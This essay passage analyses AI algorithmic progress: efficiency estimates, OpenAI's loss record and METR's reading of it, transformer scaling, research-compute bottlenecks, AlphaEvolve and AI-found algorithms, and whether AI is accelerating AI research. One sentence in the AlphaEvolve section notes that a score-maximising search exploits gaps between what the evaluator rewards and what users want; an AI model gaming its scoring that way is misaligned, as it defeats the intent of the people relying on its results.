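### Newer estimates

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three widely quoted estimates. Ho estimated a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving time of six months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year, or a halving time of seven and a half months.

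The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three figures describe different things. Ho's is about the training compute needed to predict text. Gundlach's is based on the falling price of AI models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only open models to limit the effect of competition, and Amodei's is an informed guess.

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*: an improvement of about 60-fold a year, with a plausible range of 16-fold to 60-fold. For each level on an index of model capabilities, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimate is an average of the lines' slopes, using subjective weights.

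The word "catch-up" in that title matters because once one company has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its answers, and their totals don't include the compute that went into the first model. Models also now gain much of their ability after pretraining. The high figure may therefore be right for the compute needed to repeat an achievement, but not for the compute needed to achieve it the first time.

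Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to measure the effects of better data and better models separately. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and training recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained different combinations, such as an old recipe on new data, and scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the whole period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.9 times a year.

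The following table combines each estimate with fourfold annual growth in physical compute:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 7-fold | 27% |
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.9-fold | 8-fold | 31% |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8-fold | 11-fold | 43% |
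| Gundlach and colleagues, price of use | 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 16-fold | 50% |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 64-fold | 67% |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 240-fold | 75% |

Even the lowest estimate is too large for a forecaster to ignore. Only the highest ones make hardware the smaller cause.

Patel and Han used a fifty-millionth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in their experiments, and they gave reasons to doubt that their result holds for large models. Developers have to choose a small model's training text carefully because its capacity is limited, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of poor text along with the good. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements to models also help only at large scale.

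### OpenAI's loss record

The most striking new evidence is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wanted companies to use loss to compare their models and to agree on safety measures.

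OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is an average over all the tokens, measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of OpenAI's figures, which translate into typical probabilities as follows:

| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
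|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models, leaving out one that the company had not released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

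The exact multiple is uncertain. OpenAI reported on only 13 models, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. The slower rate is also an average over very uneven progress. GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The acceleration therefore partly reflects how slow OpenAI's pretraining progress had been.

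### What could explain the faster fall

Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the fall came from compute. A rough calculation with the corrected scaling law can still show what would need explaining.

The next table assumes that the loss starts the year at 0.9 and uses three guesses for the floor, the irreducible part of the loss. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that the floor is unknown, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The table gives the growth in effective compute that would produce each year's fall in loss if OpenAI's code followed the same law as ordinary text, which it may not.

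| Assumed floor | Growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 62-fold |

With any of these floors, the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew much more slowly before 2026 than the elevenfold a year in the worked example, and more slowly even than physical compute across the industry. The rate since February 2026 could be close to elevenfold a year or far above it, depending on the floor. The slow growth before 2026 therefore clearly needs explaining, but the faster growth since then may not be exceptional.

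OpenAI probably used some of its efficiency gains to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction. GPT-4o launched in 2024 at half the price of the previous version. OpenAI also put more effort into reinforcement learning and long reasoning, neither of which this loss measures.

#### More compute and accumulated research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that combines compute and algorithms. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements all at once, and used computing power that its failed attempts had left idle. Five or six months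 separate Spud from GPT-6.2, while the largest training runs usually take three or four, which would leave time for further increases in scale.

gw did not claim that this was definitely true, but thought METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. One model supports the part about compute. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 a year or so later. More compute had therefore already achieved some of the fall that the graph shows for 2026.

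Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports the part about a stall. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. But if a sudden discovery available to everyone had caused the acceleration, both curves should bend in a similar way.

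#### Better data, or an unusual test

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase. Toby Ord objected that if OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, they would predict the test code better without improving as much on other text. He also suspected that the graph's shape might be an artifact of measurement.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested part of the objection on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He measured how well they predicted code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well, and his results changed little with the kind of text he used. This somewhat supports using code, but OpenAI's newer models could still be especially good at predicting OpenAI's code. If language models wrote some of that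 code, their successors might predict it unusually well.

A change in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may also distort the graph. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. The change could therefore make models from 2024 and 2025 look worse than they were and make the line look too flat before the bend. It would not explain a fall from one model to the next when both use the new tokenizer.

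OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little suitable test code. The small sample makes each figure less certain, but every model is tested on the same code, so random errors should partly cancel in comparisons between models.

The evidence best fits a mixture of causes. OpenAI resumed scaling up and applied several improvements together after an unusually flat period. The published data cannot show how much each cause contributed, or how much of the progress came from choosing better training text.

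### Loss and ability

Techkoll reports that METR found no speed-up in early 2026 in either its own index of capabilities or Epoch AI's. If the loss measured everything that makes a model capable, abilities should have begun to improve faster then too. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR staff suggested, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. Improvement in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

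*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The best models improve by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the 22-point gap is more than a year of progress. Kaplan likewise wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

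Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began to rise two to three times as fast around the time reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

Ivanov estimated that 52% of the progress came from something other than better prediction, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. He was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

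Estimates such as Ho's cover only pretraining, so they leave out a large part of recent progress. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning were new methods, but they also use a lot of compute, so not all of that progress is algorithmic. Here too, it is hard to divide the credit between algorithms and compute.

### Objections to dividing the credit

Researchers commonly count better data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes improvements to data quality and training techniques because they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Counting data this way is reasonable for forecasting but misleading in a dispute about whether AI needed compute or ideas.

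Patel and Han's results show how much the definition matters. If we combine them with fourfold growth in physical compute, compute accounts for about 69% of the growth in effective compute, better data about a fifth, and better model designs and training recipes only about a tenth. "Better data" itself includes both algorithms and additional information. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained algorithms to select useful pages.

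A more serious problem is that some old methods never reach the chosen level. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that compute deserved "pride of place" in forecasts because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, replied that algorithms can improve even if the number of researchers stays constant. Researchers keep adding to what is known, so their number affects how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are.

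Shulman agreed that a correlation between compute and labour could not settle the matter. He pointed to experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, which tended to give hardware the larger share. Kosoy then asked how that could be true in some obvious cases:

- Could alpha-beta pruning match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute?
- Could support vector machines, an older method of sorting data into classes, match modern image recognition with the same training data and any amount of compute?
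- Could chatbots like Eliza, a program from the 1960s that gave scripted replies, compete with GPT-3 at any scale?

With enough computing power, alpha-beta pruning could in principle play perfect Go, since the game is finite. But looking just ten moves further ahead takes about a trillion times the compute, even if the pruning works as well as it possibly can. Eliza, by contrast, would only give the same replies sooner on a faster computer.

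As an invented example, suppose an old method's success rate is 80% × C/(C + 1), where C is compute, and a new method's is 95% × C/(C + 0.2). The old method can approach 80% but never pass it.

| Target | Compute for the old method | Compute for the new method | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.15 | 7-fold |
| 70% | 7 | 0.56 | 12.5-fold |
| 79% | 79 | 0.99 | 80-fold |
| 85% | Impossible | 1.7 | No finite value |

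The same improvement can be measured as sevenfold, 80-fold or unlimited. Improvement is similarly hard to measure in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under constraints, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes. For the harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, Thorsten Koch and colleagues found in 2022 that computers had become about 20 times faster in two decades and algorithms about 50 times faster. They added that the 50-fold figure understated the algorithms' contribution, because the old programs could not solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

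The researcher Mark Xu answered Kosoy by suggesting that each algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, with steeply diminishing returns beyond it. Within the old method's range, a new algorithm might reduce the compute needed by only about a factor of ten. Its main advantage is often a much larger range. Xu thought one could still treat algorithmic progress as a fairly smooth trend, because researchers keep finding new methods as the old ones reach the end of their ranges.

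Kosoy found this interesting but doubted that a smooth relation between compute and performance would persist across very different algorithms. She also questioned forecasts based on how much compute a future AI would need if it were built with 2020 methods. If those methods stop improving before reaching that level, the figure could be astronomical and have little to do with when someone will build the system.

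Her objection does not invalidate comparisons between similar methods. Ho's data included transformers and the recurrent networks that preceded them, which read a text one word at a time. The older networks improved with scale too. But all those models were neural networks that learned to predict text. The measurements provide little evidence about how much compute the hand-written modules Moravec had expected would need to achieve the same abilities, or whether any amount would be enough.

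## Whether better algorithms themselves depend on computing power

Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency probably can't grow independently, although estimates of effective compute treat them as if they could. Some algorithms help much more when compute is plentiful, researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI models trained with enormous amounts of compute now find algorithms themselves.

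### Improvements that pay off at scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the improvements responsible. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training text, still left the total gain below 100-fold.

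They then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method halves its reducible loss with every thousandfold increase in compute, and a new method does so with every hundredfold increase. Both have the same loss at one unit of compute:

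| Reducible loss | Compute for the old method | Compute for the new method | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 1/4 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1/8 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000-fold |

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the two loss curves are straight lines that start at the same point and spread apart. If companies buy more compute every year, anyone who compares the methods annually will record steady algorithmic progress, even though the new method never changes.

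A likely reason for the transformer's steeper curve is that it makes better use of long texts. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving about 100 tokens into the passage. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-length list of numbers, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier word.

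Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model of 2023, and divided up the gain since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the gain, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Hoffmann's correction to the balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

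Together, these changes make training about 3,360 times as efficient, a gain of 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes help large models much more than small ones. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for about 35% of the growth in effective compute, but improvements that help models of every size equally account for only about 4%. This calculation leaves out better training text, which Patel and Han found to be the largest source of efficiency gains in their experiments.

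The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the curves are extrapolated over roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. The reconstruction is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, perhaps because Gundlach and colleagues did not test some improvements, including those to data, or because Ho's estimate is too high. The general result is more secure, because the gap was already widening within the range they tested.

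The gain came from both the transformer and compute. A company that had spent the same money on LSTMs would have got much worse models, and the transformer would have been far less valuable if nobody had been able to train large versions of it.

The same measurements make McCarthy's position harder to defend. Suppose someone at Stanford had thought of the transformer in 1976. In the easiest of these comparisons, the transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM about eight times as much. At a million operations a second, the PDP-10 would have taken 32 years to train the transformer and 250 years to train the LSTM, so the inventor could not have found out that the idea was a good one.

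### How much compute research needs

Hoffmann's correction, for example, was hard to discover with small models. Kaplan's advice on balancing model size and data worked about as well as Hoffmann's at the scale Kaplan's team had tested, and was worse only at larger scales. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers with little compute would reject them.

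The transformer is a counterexample. The larger network that Vaswani and colleagues trained in 2017 took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a twenty-millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, and it beat the best recurrent networks at translation. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated in 2025 that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Many good ideas therefore need only a modest amount of compute by current standards, though far more than anyone had in 1976.

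Companies nevertheless spend a great deal on experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work rather than to the final training runs of released models. This shows that OpenAI values experiments, but not how much slower its research would be without them.

Economists approach that question through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for the research output Y from labour L and compute K is:

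Y = (½L^r + ½K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L times K. The next table gives the increase in research output if labour grows and compute stays the same:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 250,000-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase |

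If σ is 2, a million AI researchers could transform the field without any new chips, but if it is 0.5, they could at most double the speed of research. σ depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A team that can work out on paper which two of twenty ideas are worth testing needs a tenth of the compute required to test them all. Extra thought saves much less if an idea's value becomes clear only in a full-size training run.

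*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In the other, where experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models, σ was about zero. The data on research compute and wages were too poor to show which model is right, but the estimate depends on whether experiments have to grow in this way.

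Others put more weight on labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, their combined work should grow far faster, and technology should advance far faster too. But AI needs chips to do this work, so the argument also relies on computing power.

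AI research therefore needs compute for several purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the next model as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour, but notes that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could still prevent the runaway progress it studies.

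A recent experiment suggests that compute is of limited use to a researcher without good ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one people had just published, which the agents had never seen. The published technique has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covered only one technique, and agents may do better on others.

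### Algorithms found by search

AI has done better when a computer can score each attempt automatically. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines language models with a procedure modelled on natural selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), it works roughly as follows:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple program that solves it, usually badly, along with an evaluator that scores solutions.
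2. Language models modify some of the better programs found so far.
3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The process repeats, with high-scoring programs more likely to provide the starting points for the next round.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's calculations. The ordinary method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. When applied repeatedly to blocks of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method.

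Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also reduced the compute needed to train its successors. It sped up one of the matrix routines used to train Gemini, the company's language model, by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's searches needed thousands of outputs from its language models, whereas those of its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions. AlphaEvolve's language models were much stronger, so compute used to train them seems to have replaced some of the compute used for searching. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so such searches do not always require a large company's own models.

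Human labour remained important. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A program searching for a high score will exploit any gap between what the score rewards and what its user wants, and people often discover such gaps only from the early results.

### Discoveries in theory

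OpenAI's discoveries of October and November 2026 went further in theory but have had less practical value so far. The Fourier transform converts a series of samples, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Calculating it directly for a million samples takes about 10^12 operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n operations for n samples, or about 20 million for a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

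OpenAI's model first found a way to do slightly better than n log n. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes the improvement as holding only in "some VERY theoretical sense". In November OpenAI proved that the minimum is about n times the square root of log n. This result applies to linear circuits, a standard model in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). For a million samples, the minimum is about 4.5 million operations, again ignoring constants. The 1965 algorithm cut the work by a factor of about 50,000, and the new one could cut it by a further factor of four or five at most.

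The model also found a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that mathematicians widely believed the previous bound, n log n, to be the best possible. The new method divides that bound by a small power of log n. If the exponent were 0.01, multiplying two numbers of a billion bits would take about 3% fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

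The result most relevant to AI is on matrix multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the work of multiplying n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, compared with n cubed for the ordinary method. For n = 10,000, the exponents alone imply a thousandfold saving, so neural networks would need far less computation if the constant factors were small.

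Most of the algorithms that AI has recently discovered are probably faster only for inputs bigger than anyone will ever use. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) calls most of them "galactic" for this reason. They show that AI can find algorithms that experts had thought impossible, but they have not yet made AI cheaper to train.

There seems to be no published figure for the compute used in these searches. Harvey credits the model with brilliant ideas as well as perseverance "against unfathomable odds", so the method apparently went beyond exhaustive search.

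The elliptic-curve records of 2026 relied more on a human idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank is the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used AI and computing power to extend a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which looks for exceptional members of families of curves already known to have high rank.

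The elliptic-curve searches used compute to get more out of a known idea. OpenAI's model produced new ideas, but only after training that used a vast amount of compute and human writing. In that case, faster computers helped to produce the kind of fundamental ideas that McCarthy had treated as an alternative to faster computers.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

In 1976 Moravec expected clumsy programs on powerful computers to help improve themselves, and good systems to arrive sooner "because more of the labor has been done by machines". AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since it makes many clumsy attempts, keeps the best and has improved the training of the models it depends on. But it reduced training time by only 1%. One gain of that size does not make research accelerate, and the next may be harder to find.

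The companies' own evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), by the news site Decrypt, reports that Google credited the model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. However, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), by The News International, reports that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

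The two statements are compatible if AI's help has replaced other sources of progress that were slowing down, or if it became important only in the weeks between the statements. The report is better evidence because it tested for an overall acceleration, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement in an interview. The News International reports that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that people still have to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

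Even very fast programming might not speed up research much. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: three for programming, two for deciding what to try and five for running experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 7.3 weeks. If AI does all the programming and deciding instantly, the experiments still take five weeks. Further gains require faster computers or experiments that need less compute.

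The evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic is stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Even with a doubling, experiments could still become a limit later, as the ten-week example shows.

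If METR is right, the feedback that Moravec described has begun, but about 40 years later than he hoped. Faster computers and better compilers helped programmers throughout that time without starting the feedback. It began only after language models learned to program from an enormous amount of human-written code, a source of ability that Moravec's 1976 essay does not mention.
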